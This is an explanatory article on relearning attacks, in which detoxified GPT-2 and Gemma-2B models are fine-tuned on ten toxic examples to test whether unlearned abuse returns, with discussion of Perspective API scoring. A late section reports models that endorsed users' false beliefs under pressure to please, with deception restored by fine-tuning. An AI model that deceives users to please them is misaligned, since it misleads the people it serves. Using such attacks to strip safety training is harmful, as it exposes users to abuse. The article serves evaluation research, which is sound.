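# Relearning attacks on language models that have unlearned toxic behaviour

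## Unlearning, detoxification and relearning attacks

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen behaviour while keeping its other abilities. When the behaviour is writing insults, slurs and threats, researchers usually call this detoxification. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small amount of data to test whether the old behaviour comes back. Toxic language often does, at least in part, and how much returns depends heavily on how the developers detoxified the model.

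A language model picks up toxic language during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next, whether or not the text is toxic. If people on a forum tend to answer a certain kind of remark with abuse, a model that predicts them well will predict abuse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people with very different goals and skills wrote the training data, and that some of what they wrote is not worth imitating.

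The main experiments on relearned toxicity start from models without the further training that commercial developers normally add to discourage toxic output. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, used two sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the base version of Gemma-2B, an open model from Google. They deliberately left out the safety-tuned versions, and chose small models so they could trace changes layer by layer and token by token. All of these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, which limits how far the results generalise.

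Both the unlearning and the attack use fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights. For each selected weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. For a square matrix with 2,048 rows and a rank of 8, that means training about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues applied full fine-tuning to GPT-2 and LoRA to Gemma-2B, so a difference between the two models' results may come partly from the fine-tuning method.

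### Forget sets and retain sets

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard formulation of unlearning, which divides the training data into a forget set, containing the examples to be unlearned, and a retain set, containing everything else. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set alone would achieve this by definition, but it is usually too expensive for a large model, so nearly all practical methods are approximations.

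Toxicity fits this scheme loosely. The dataset that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used, here called PairToxicity, comes from 2024 work by Lee and colleagues and holds 24,576 prompts built from Wikipedia sentences. Each prompt has two machine-written continuations, one nontoxic and one toxic. A language model produced the nontoxic one by taking the most probable token at every step, while a toxicity detector steered the generation of the toxic one towards abuse. The nontoxic continuations form the retain set and the toxic ones the forget set.

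So the forget set here is a collection of illustrations. It does not list the documents from which GPT-2 learned to be abusive, and taking these particular sentences out of the pretraining data would achieve nothing, since they were never in it. The developer hopes that training against some 25,000 specimens will carry over to the whole behaviour. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, define unlearning in a way that suits this case better: the system should no longer "exhibit or retain" the knowledge or behaviour that the examples demonstrate, while its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same. Exhibiting and retaining can come apart, and relearning attacks exist because they do. (The same paper elsewhere speaks of "suppression or removal" as if either would do, which is fairly typical of how loosely people use the word.)

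### Four methods of detoxification

Four existing methods recur in the comparisons. Two act on the probabilities of whole texts, and two act on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts for the same prompt, here a nontoxic and a toxic continuation. It compares each text's probability with its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and the loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight in each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

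NPO (negative preference optimization) is DPO without the preferred text. Its loss falls as the unwanted text becomes less probable than it was under the original model. Zhang and colleagues designed it to replace gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set. Gradient ascent keeps updating the model at full strength after the text has become improbable, and the model soon produces gibberish. NPO's updates shrink as the text becomes unlikely. The toxicity experiments combine NPO with an ordinary language-modelling loss on the retain set.

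*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) to remove knowledge useful for weapons from language models. Training minimises the distance between a fixed random vector and the model's hidden states at a chosen layer on text from the forget set. A second loss term penalises changes to the hidden states on retain text.

Circuit breakers (CB), published by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2024, also scrambles the hidden states on unwanted text, but without a fixed random target. Its loss penalises hidden states on that text for pointing in the same direction as the original model's, and a second term again keeps the states on retain text close to the original. Neither CB nor RMU was designed for detoxification, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues adapted both to compare them with their own method, REPO. REPO trains the hidden states on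 toxic text to be indistinguishable from those on nontoxic text.

### Making an output unlikely and removing the ability

A model that has stopped producing slurs may have lost the internal mechanism that produced them, or it may still have that mechanism while a later step steers the output away from slurs. The two cases are hard to tell apart with ordinary prompts because the outputs look the same.

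The clearest example comes from work on image classifiers. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) imagine a network that recognises handwritten digits and has to forget the digit 9. An engineer could delete the output for 9. The network would then never answer "9", but every earlier layer would still compute what it did before. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) write that hiding an output in this way is "not proper forgetting", because the information is still in the model, though no longer visible from outside.

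DPO and NPO are open to the same suspicion. Their losses depend only on output probabilities, so training can fully achieve its objective while leaving the internal features of toxicity in place. NPO's updates even shrink once the unwanted text has become improbable, whether or not those features remain. This is not quite a defect in DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a way to select the desired behaviour from a model's wide knowledge and abilities. They give the example of a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes without making them, and a model used for content moderation likewise has to recognise insults. It becomes a problem when someone assumes that selecting one behaviour deletes the alternative.

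Unlearning methods that act on hidden states may also fail to remove the knowledge they target. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of representation misdirection, which found that much of the method's effect came from noise that the model injects once it detects harmful text, and that the knowledge itself was less affected. Such a model must still be able to detect harmful text.

If unlearning has removed an ability, restoring it should take about as much data and training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Removal cannot make the ability impossible to teach, since even a model trained on text without insults could learn to write them from enough examples. A report of a relearning attack therefore has to state how much data and training the attack used.

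### The attack and who can carry it out

In a relearning attack, the attacker takes a model *M*ᵤ, made by unlearning toxic behaviour in an original model *M*₀, and fine-tunes it on a small set *D* for a fixed number of steps at a fixed learning rate. This produces a model *M*ᵣ. If *T*(*M*) is a model's average toxicity on a set of test prompts, the attacker compares *T*(*M*ᵣ) with *T*(*M*ᵤ), using *T*(*M*₀) as the measure of how toxic the model was before unlearning. A large rise from *T*(*M*ᵤ) to *T*(*M*ᵣ) after little fine-tuning suggests that much of the behaviour had survived the unlearning.

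In the main toxicity experiments, *D* is either ten toxic continuations drawn at random from the forget set or a larger number of nontoxic ones from the retain set. Training runs for three passes over the data, and the researchers average the results of three runs. The attack changes the model's weights, unlike a jailbreak, in which the attacker searches for a prompt that gets past an unchanged model's safeguards.

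*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who has neither the original model nor the complete forget set, but can fine-tune the unlearned model, commonly in one of two ways. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a model whose weights have been published. If the weights are secret but the company sells fine-tuning as a service, a customer can upload a dataset and use the altered model through an interface. The company could screen uploads for slurs, but this would not prevent relearning if harmless data can also revive toxicity.

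Relearning attacks are only a hypothetical threat for the models in the toxicity experiments, because anyone who wants a toxic GPT-2 can download the original. The threat becomes practical when a developer releases only the detoxified version. Until then, the attack is mainly useful for studying what the unlearning did.

Fine-tuning can also undo unlearning when nobody intends harm. A firm that fine-tunes a detoxified model on its own customer correspondence follows the same steps as an attacker, with a different *D* and usually a larger budget. Barez and colleagues list the return of unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning, even on small amounts of benign and unrelated data, as an open problem for published models and for proprietary ones that customers can fine-tune. The firm may be less likely than an attacker to notice what came back, because the attacker measures it.

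### Where the test came from

Researchers measured how fast networks relearned before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues compared several ways of making small image classifiers forget either a hundred pictures or an entire class, and found that error rates could mislead. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they made a network forget one class by running training backwards on its pictures. Judged by its outputs alone, the network seemed to have forgotten the class almost perfectly. It misclassified practically every picture of that class, as did a network retrained without the class, and the two had similar error rates on the general test set (20.2 and 21.1 per cent).

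They then fine-tuned the treated networks on the forgotten pictures and counted the epochs, or full passes over the data, until the loss fell to a set threshold. Networks that had forgotten by backwards training or by training on random labels recovered very quickly. Those whose weights the researchers had scrubbed with carefully shaped noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the pictures. In 2020 Golatkar and colleagues refined the measure by setting the threshold at the original network's loss on the forgotten data. At the end of that year Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, refined it further. They moved to a larger network, counted training iterations and reported them relative to a retrained network. They remarked that this test is harder to defend against than the others because it exploits full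 knowledge of the weights.

The first relearning tests on language models, from 2023 and 2024, mostly used the forget data itself for fine-tuning, and a small amount was enough to restore the unlearned knowledge. But the models may simply have learned the material again from those examples, so in 2024 Hu and colleagues kept the answers out of the fine-tuning set. In one experiment, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books could no longer name the character who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After fine-tuning on passages from the books that never mention Hermione Granger, it named her. Hu and colleagues called this benign relearning and concluded that the methods they tested had obscured the knowledge without removing it.

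Those findings concern facts and hazardous knowledge, and later work shows that not all harmless data restores them. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples from the forget set or closely related to it fully restored hazardous knowledge, while irrelevant samples did not restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the return of unlearned facts to fine-tuning on sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones, even when they are about different people or things. Data on the same topic in a different format did not bring the facts back.

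The relearning test is now close to routine on such material. In *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026), each model unlearns a tenth of a dataset, the forget set, and then trains on a random tenth of that set. As a control, a model that never saw the forget set goes through the same fine-tuning.

In February 2026, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues applied the relearning test to toxicity. They fine-tuned on either a few forget examples or a larger retain sample, a choice taken from earlier work on hazardous knowledge by Łucki and colleagues. The results are harder to interpret for toxicity than for knowledge. An experimenter can keep the answer to a factual question out of the fine-tuning set, but ten toxic continuations demonstrate the very behaviour under test, so if toxicity rises after training on them, some of the rise may be new learning. A rise after training on nontoxic text would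 be harder to explain that way, because the text contains no abuse to copy. The results also depend on how toxicity is scored, since no single word or answer marks its return.

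## How toxicity is measured

Researchers measure a model's average toxicity by having it continue a fixed set of prompts and using an automatic classifier to score each continuation between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, the prompts come from PairToxicity and a second collection, here called RealToxicity. The scores come from Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw runs and will shut down on 31 December 2026.

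### PairToxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built PairToxicity to study how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. Each prompt is a sentence from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and is paired with a toxic and a nontoxic continuation. They generated both with GPT-2, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, for the nontoxic continuation. For the toxic one they used PPLM (plug and play language models), which steers a model's output during generation without changing its weights.

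PPLM needs a classifier that can tell from the model's hidden states whether a text is toxic. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, which computes a single weighted sum of a hidden state and turns it into a probability. Their training data were 561,808 online comments from a Jigsaw dataset, each with a label of toxic or nontoxic. They averaged GPT-2's last-layer hidden states over each comment and trained the probe to predict the label from that average. On the tenth of the comments that they had held back, the probe was right 94 per cent of the time. (Accuracy can flatter a classifier here. If nine comments in ten are harmless, one that calls everything harmless already gets 90 per cent.)

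While GPT-2 generates text, PPLM calculates how to change GPT-2's activations so that the probe rates the text as more toxic. It makes these changes in small steps, and GPT-2 then generates the next token from the altered activations. PPLM aims to produce a text *y* with probability proportional to *p*(*y*) × *p*(toxic | *y*), so that the result is both likely under GPT-2 and toxic according to the probe.

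Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues argue that the artificial pairs keep topic and length from being confused with toxicity, because both continuations follow the same prompt. This is an advantage over comparing forum abuse with encyclopedia articles. But the toxic half contains only text that the probe classifies as toxic, and the words closest to the probe's direction are nearly all obscenities. The collection therefore probably contains a lot of swearing but little sarcasm, stereotyping or politely worded contempt. GPT-2 also produced the two halves differently. Greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive, while PPLM text comes from a model with altered activations, so a training method that learns to tell the halves apart may partly be learning that difference.

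Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues score the nontoxic and toxic halves separately. The original GPT-2 Small averages 0.046 on the nontoxic half and 0.28 on the toxic half. The halves share their prompts, so the model presumably receives some of the existing continuation before it writes its own. The PairToxicity scores in the attack experiments appear to be for the toxic half.

### RealToxicity

A model could learn to avoid PPLM's style of abuse and remain abusive elsewhere, so researchers test for this with prompts that people wrote. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It used Perspective to score the sentences and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, because a random sample would have contained very little toxic text. Each prompt is the first half of a sentence, about twelve tokens long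 on average.

Gehman and colleagues had five models, including GPT-2, write 25 continuations for every prompt. The much smaller "challenge" subset consists of the prompts for which every model produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9. They counted 1,225 such prompts, but Lee and colleagues and the relearning study both use 1,199. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. Others look innocent but end in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which makes a particular kind of ending more likely.

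The RealToxicity prompts are unfamiliar to the unlearned models in both source and style, and a method that succeeds on PairToxicity does not always do as well on them. Circuit breakers reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity by 57 per cent on PairToxicity but by only 35 per cent on RealToxicity. The prompts may be more familiar to the original GPT-2, because Gehman and colleagues drew them from an open recreation of its training corpus and found at least 2.3 million documents that occur in both. RealToxicity is therefore closer than PairToxicity to the kind of text from which GPT-2 learned to produce abuse.

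The selection also makes the scores extreme, because every prompt had already led five models to produce toxic text. A user making ordinary requests would see far less abuse.

### What a Perspective score means

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective also scores threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity, but the relearning experiments use only the general toxicity score.

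According to the service's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, the score is a probability, and a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten readers would perceive the comment as toxic. On this reading, the score measures how many people would object but not how strongly, so a crude insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled death threat.

Gehman and colleagues accept this reading of the scores because Jigsaw calibrated the classifier's output. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reject it. They argue that because Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half nontoxic, the scores match neither the severity of a text nor its annotators' level of agreement. The choice of cutoff supports their argument. Gehman and colleagues count a text as toxic from 0.5 upwards, but Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something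 Just Like TRuST*, found that a cutoff of 0.20 best fitted their own human labels.

An average toxicity score of 0.2 could mean that every continuation scored 0.2, or that a fifth of them scored 0.9 and the rest almost nothing, so it does not show that a fifth of the continuations are toxic. An average of 0.5 is just as ambiguous, though in either case the model is producing a lot of text that readers would object to. Comparing scores is safer than interpreting one alone. If the same classifier rates the same model at 0.2 before an attack and 0.4 after it, the model has become more toxic by that classifier's standard, though not necessarily twice as toxic.

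Rare but severe outputs barely affect an average toxicity score. Suppose a detoxified model answers 1,187 of the 1,199 challenge prompts with bland text that scores 0.05, and the other twelve with violent threats that score 0.95. Its average is 0.059, compared with 0.05 without the threats, though a developer would care a great deal about those twelve responses. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, similarly says that one toxic suggestion in a hundred is already likely to be very problematic for an application.

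Gehman and colleagues sample 25 continuations per prompt and report two figures that capture occasional toxic output. The first is the highest score among the 25, averaged over the prompts. The second is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2 produced such a continuation for 48 per cent of the prompts that were not themselves toxic. The relearning study reports plain averages, so an attack that revived only occasional extreme abuse would hardly show in its results.

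### The original models' scores

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues give these averages for the models before unlearning.

| Original model | PairToxicity | RealToxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.281 | 0.513 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.208 | 0.486 |

Gemma-2B, which is newer and played no part in choosing the challenge prompts, still scores nearly as high on them as GPT-2.

The figures in the GPT-2 row are uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, GPT-2 Small has almost identical averages, 0.281 and 0.512. The two sizes may be equally toxic, or the smaller model's figures may have been put in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues measured GPT-2 Medium on the same 1,199 prompts and got 0.453. Different text generation settings or a different version of Perspective could explain the gap. If the original toxicity was lower, the same rise after an attack would be a larger share of it.

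### Checking that the model still writes sensibly

Perspective does not check whether a text makes sense, so a model that answers every prompt with scrambled syllables will tend to get a low toxicity score. On the toxic half of PairToxicity, GPT-2 Small scored almost the same after unlearning with DPO (0.151) as after RMU (0.153), but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that most of what the RMU model wrote on toxic prompts was unintelligible.

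They connect this with the model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 18 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. That was the original GPT-2 Small's figure on the toxic continuations. After RMU it was about 2,080.

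A detoxified model should assign low probability to abusive text, so high perplexity on toxic text is not bad in itself. REPO raised this perplexity from 18 to 71. The jump to 2,080 is large enough to suggest general breakdown. The unintelligible samples are more direct evidence of breakdown, but the paper prints outputs for only one prompt from each test set.

Researchers therefore also measure perplexity on neutral text, where it should barely change. GPT-2 Small's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 28.0 to 28.2 after REPO. This check can still miss a failure like RMU's, because a model may predict Wikipedia text well and yet produce incoherent text on the prompts used to test toxicity. To catch such failures, researchers have to read the outputs or measure their fluency separately.

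The second check is an F1 score, which compares a model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence with the real one. Precision *P* is the fraction of the model's tokens that occur in the real continuation, and recall *R* is the fraction of the real continuation's tokens that occur in the model's. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The original GPT-2 scores only 0.193 because a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways, so all that matters is whether the score falls after unlearning.

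A steady F1 score is weak evidence that a model still writes well. F1 ignores word order, so a shuffled sentence scores as well as the original. In one control experiment, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the nontoxic continuations. Perplexity on WikiText-2 worsened sharply, from 28.0 to 45.8, but F1 fell only from 0.193 to 0.186.

### One company's idea of toxicity

People disagree about which comments are toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85 per cent of the comments they rated. Any single toxicity score depends on a choice about how to resolve such disagreements, and Jigsaw made that choice for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw was itself inconsistent. Its public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a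 discussion, but its instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. The definition also fits poorly when GPT-2 is continuing an encyclopedia sentence, because there is no discussion for anyone to leave.

The classifier's scores depend heavily on particular words. Hartmann and colleagues report that it too often flags harmless uses, including reclaimed slurs and African-American English, and regularly misses implied hatred. *Toxic Bias* (2023) describes earlier work in which well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered a message's score. A model that stopped producing slurs but still produced contemptuous text could therefore appear detoxified. Likewise, an attack that restored only veiled abuse might not change the average score.

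Perspective also seems to be less reliable on machine-written text, which is the only kind that relearning studies score. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements and found a correlation of 0.83 on 100 web documents, but 0.65 on 100 texts written by GPT-2. Both samples were small, and three of the researchers judged the texts.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used only Perspective, with no human raters, because they wanted results comparable with earlier papers. They note that REPO never trains against Perspective's scores, so it cannot have learned to fool Perspective in particular. The test is still not fully independent, because much the same notion of toxicity underlies the training data, the prompts and the grading. The probe behind PairToxicity was trained on Jigsaw's comments, and Gehman and colleagues chose the challenge prompts by their Perspective scores.

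### Silent updates and the closure

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time without numbering the versions or announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect on published results in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023 they rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection, originally scored in 2020, and the number of toxic prompts dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. For a detoxification method only a few months old, the average highest score on the same text fell from 0.33 to 0.24.

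This is a good reason not to compare Lee and colleagues' score of 0.453 with the later study's 0.513 to draw conclusions about GPT-2. Comparisons within one study are sound if the researchers scored all the texts with the same version, but outsiders cannot check that. Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and to rescore older outputs before comparing new methods with them.

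After 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to follow the second half of that advice. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no help in moving to another tool and says there is now less demand for a standalone service of this kind. Other researchers will still be able to repeat the unlearning and the attack on GPT-2, but they will not be able to place the new outputs on the published scale. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive will help people judge how closely a successor agrees with Perspective on those texts, but it cannot provide Perspective scores for text that models generate after the service closes.

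### Open replacements

One candidate comes from TRuST, a 2025 dataset by Atil and colleagues that combines about 300,000 examples from earlier collections. Six trained students labelled 11,498 of them by hand. BERT and RoBERTa, two small open language models, learned to classify toxicity from these labels and reached F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.79 on held-back examples, compared with 0.59 for Perspective. (This F1 uses the same formula as before, but counts correctly identified toxic texts instead of shared words.) Perspective was right on only half of the examples, little better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favoured BERT and RoBERTa, because the same annotators labelled both their training data and the test examples. Those annotators agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

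Unlearning research has already begun to make the switch. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) unlearned toxicity in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on the same challenge prompts. They scored the outputs with the BERT-based TRuST classifier, which they judge to generalise better than the alternatives. Their averages are on a different scale from Perspective's, so readers cannot use the published numbers to rank their method against REPO.

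Hartmann and colleagues review several other options and find none that is both reproducible and clear about what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so reflects Jigsaw's notion of toxicity, including a tendency to treat all profanity as toxic. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open language models for content moderation, take a written policy as part of their input, so the definition of toxicity depends on who writes the policy. OpenAI's moderation service is free but closed, and the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did.

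A researcher who uses an open classifier can at least keep a copy of the exact version that produced a result. Old experiments can also be rescored with a newer classifier if the researchers saved the generated texts as well as the average scores.

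## Fine-tuning on toxic examples

Fine-tuning on ten toxic texts is enough to bring back part of the toxicity that most of these methods remove. In the main experiments, the attack raised the toxicity score on both test sets for nine of the ten combinations of model and method. Most of the attacked models stayed less toxic than their original versions, but two became considerably more toxic, so fine-tuning must have added toxicity to those two as well as restoring what had been removed.

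### The procedure

For each run of the attack, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues drew ten toxic continuations at random from PairToxicity, fine-tuned the detoxified model on them for three epochs and scored it on both test sets. The paper does not give the attack's batch size (the number of examples behind each update of the weights). The attack made three updates if all ten examples went into one batch, and thirty if they went in one at a time. Unlearning took thousands of updates, since GPT-2 Medium went through its training data ten times in batches of 64, which comes to 3,840 updates if it trained on all of PairToxicity.

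The attack's updates may have been larger than those of some unlearning methods, though. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 0.00001 in the attack on GPT-2 Medium. DPO and NPO had used a tenth of that to detoxify the model, REPO half, and circuit breakers five times as much. In the attack on Gemma-2B the rate was 0.00005. REPO and RMU had used the same rate for unlearning, DPO a fifth of it, and NPO a tenth. Every method faced the same attack, so the attack's strength relative to the training it had to undo varied between methods.

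### Scores before and after the attack

Each cell gives the average toxicity score before and after fine-tuning on the ten toxic examples.

| Model and test set | Original | REPO | NPO | DPO | RMU | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, PairToxicity | 0.281 | 0.116 → 0.169 | 0.143 → 0.202 | 0.144 → 0.200 | 0.215 → 0.253 | 0.120 → 0.438 |
| GPT-2 Medium, RealToxicity | 0.513 | 0.206 → 0.294 | 0.230 → 0.377 | 0.224 → 0.357 | 0.363 → 0.463 | 0.332 → 0.678 |
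| Gemma-2B, PairToxicity | 0.208 | 0.083 → 0.108 | 0.247 → 0.255 | 0.146 → 0.169 | 0.206 → 0.329 | 0.160 → 0.161 |
| Gemma-2B, RealToxicity | 0.486 | 0.215 → 0.257 | 0.439 → 0.461 | 0.244 → 0.304 | 0.356 → 0.579 | 0.412 → 0.402 |

These figures come from the paper's table and differ from those in its text. According to the text, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.119 on PairToxicity with REPO after relearning on toxic examples, and 0.148 with both NPO and DPO. In the table, those are the scores after fine-tuning on nontoxic text, and the scores after fine-tuning on toxic examples are 0.169 with REPO, 0.202 with NPO and 0.200 with DPO. The text also gives PairToxicity scores of 0.207, 0.245 and 0.237 after fine-tuning on nontoxic text, but the table lists these under RealToxicity.

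The table is much more plausible than the prose, which would mean that nontoxic text nearly doubled REPO's score, from 0.116 to 0.207, while toxic text left it almost unchanged. In a similar error elsewhere in the paper, the prose gives GPT-2 Small a perplexity of 34 after training on the nontoxic continuations alone, but the corresponding table gives 45.8 and lists 34.0 one row down, for a different method. The mix-up over REPO's scores does not affect the paper's main claim, since REPO has the lowest score after the attack in either version, but it makes the return of toxicity look much smaller than it was.

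### Toxicity also rises on unfamiliar prompts

The attacked models became more toxic on prompts from the web as well as on Wikipedia prompts, even though all ten attack texts continue Wikipedia sentences. The rise was usually larger on the web prompts. With DPO, GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score rose by 0.056 on PairToxicity, which uses Wikipedia prompts, and by 0.133 on RealToxicity, which uses web prompts. With NPO, it rose by 0.059 and 0.147.

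Scores have more room to rise on the challenge prompts, because the original model scores almost twice as high on them. Even so, a model that had only memorised ten sentences, or learned the patterns of PPLM's text, should have changed much less on prompts that people wrote. The fine-tuning seems to have made the models more likely to produce abusive text in general. Detoxification had also carried over from PairToxicity to RealToxicity, and fine-tuning on ten examples reversed some of that too.

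RealToxicity also shows more clearly how REPO compares with DPO and NPO on GPT-2 Medium. On PairToxicity, all three scores rose by nearly the same amount, between 0.053 and 0.059, so REPO finished lower mainly because it started lower. On RealToxicity, the three scores started close together, at 0.206, 0.224 and 0.230, and REPO's rose by only 0.088.

The Gemma-2B results are harder to interpret because several methods had barely detoxified the model before the attack. NPO had made it slightly more toxic than the original on PairToxicity (0.247 against 0.208) and only a little less toxic on RealToxicity. RMU had not changed the PairToxicity score, and circuit breakers had reduced both scores modestly. A relearning attack can restore little toxicity in such a model, so the nearly flat scores for NPO and circuit breakers are weak evidence that their unlearning lasts. Only REPO and DPO had lowered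 both scores substantially, and their RealToxicity scores rose by 0.042 and 0.060 after the attack.

These increases are less than half as large as those for the same two methods on GPT-2 Medium. Gemma-2B may be harder to make toxic again, or the attack on it may have been weaker, since it used LoRA and a different learning rate. The attack was still strong enough to raise the RealToxicity score of the Gemma model treated with RMU by 0.223.

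### More toxic than the original

An attack that only revived old behaviour should not raise a model's toxicity score above its original level. After the attack, GPT-2 Medium unlearned with circuit breakers scored 0.438 on PairToxicity and 0.678 on RealToxicity, compared with 0.281 and 0.513 originally. Gemma-2B unlearned with RMU scored 0.329 and 0.579, compared with 0.208 and 0.486 originally. Gemma-2B unlearned with NPO also finished above its original PairToxicity score, but it was already above that score before the attack. The uncertainty about GPT-2 Medium's original scores is too small to explain the increases with circuit breakers.

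Fine-tuning can change how often a model produces abuse without teaching it new words. GPT-2 generated the abuse in PairToxicity, so it already had the vocabulary. The original GPT-2 sometimes continues a neutral sentence with abuse, whereas abuse follows the neutral sentence in every one of the ten attack texts.

Why this happened with circuit breakers and RMU is less clear. RMU had left GPT-2 Small writing mostly gibberish on toxic prompts. A little fine-tuning might restore fluent writing and so raise the model's toxicity score, which could explain a return to the original level but not a rise beyond it. Both methods scramble the model's hidden states, so perhaps these no longer kept it to its old balance of toxic and nontoxic text, and ten toxic examples were enough to set a new one. Circuit breakers had also changed GPT-2 Medium at a learning rate fifty times DPO's, which may have left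 the model easier to change with fine-tuning. But RMU and REPO used the same learning rate on Gemma-2B, and only the RMU model's toxicity rose above its original level.

Because ten examples pushed one model past its original score, the smaller rises are also harder to interpret. Some of the increase from 0.224 to 0.357 with DPO may also be new learning. An obvious control would be to fine-tune the original GPT-2 on the same ten texts. If its score rose by 0.1, a similar rise in a detoxified model would be weaker evidence that hidden toxic behaviour had returned. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues do not report this control, though it would take very little compute.

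Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, ran such a control for deception. They tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Both often endorsed a user's false belief when the system prompt told them to please the user, though they answered correctly when asked neutrally. One of the unlearning methods trained the models to give their neutral answers under this pressure too. The attack then consisted of ten fine-tuning steps on ten deceptive answers from the forget set.

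The share of deceptive answers to questions outside the attack set rose from 1.1 to 65.2 per cent in QwQ and from 4.9 to 82.5 per cent in the DeepSeek model. The original models had scored 71.1 and 63.1 per cent, so the DeepSeek model ended up more deceptive than it was before unlearning, much as models treated with circuit breakers and RMU ended up more toxic. Ten examples from questions not used in the unlearning worked about as well or better. Tang and Khanna then gave the same ten deceptive answers to the original models. Of the questions those models had answered honestly before, QwQ now answered 44 per cent deceptively, and the DeepSeek model 31 per cent.

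They conclude that fine-tuning on ten examples restores removed deception far more readily than it creates new deception. The figures support this, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because questions on which the original model stayed honest under pressure are likely to be the ones where deception is hardest to induce. The control also shows that ten examples can teach a model a good deal.

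### How far to trust the figures

Each score after the attack is an average of three runs, and the paper does not report how much the runs differed. They could have differed quite a lot, since ten texts are a tiny sample from more than 24,000 and some samples will be more toxic than others. One run with unusually toxic examples could noticeably raise the average.

The paper gives two scores for GPT-2 Small after unlearning with REPO on PairToxicity, 0.096 and 0.102, and two on RealToxicity, about 0.21 and 0.191. If these come from separate runs of the same method, RealToxicity scores can differ by about 0.02 by chance, even before any attack. NPO's rise of 0.022 on Gemma-2B is about that size, and the small drop with circuit breakers is probably noise. The rises for DPO, NPO and REPO on GPT-2 Medium are much larger.

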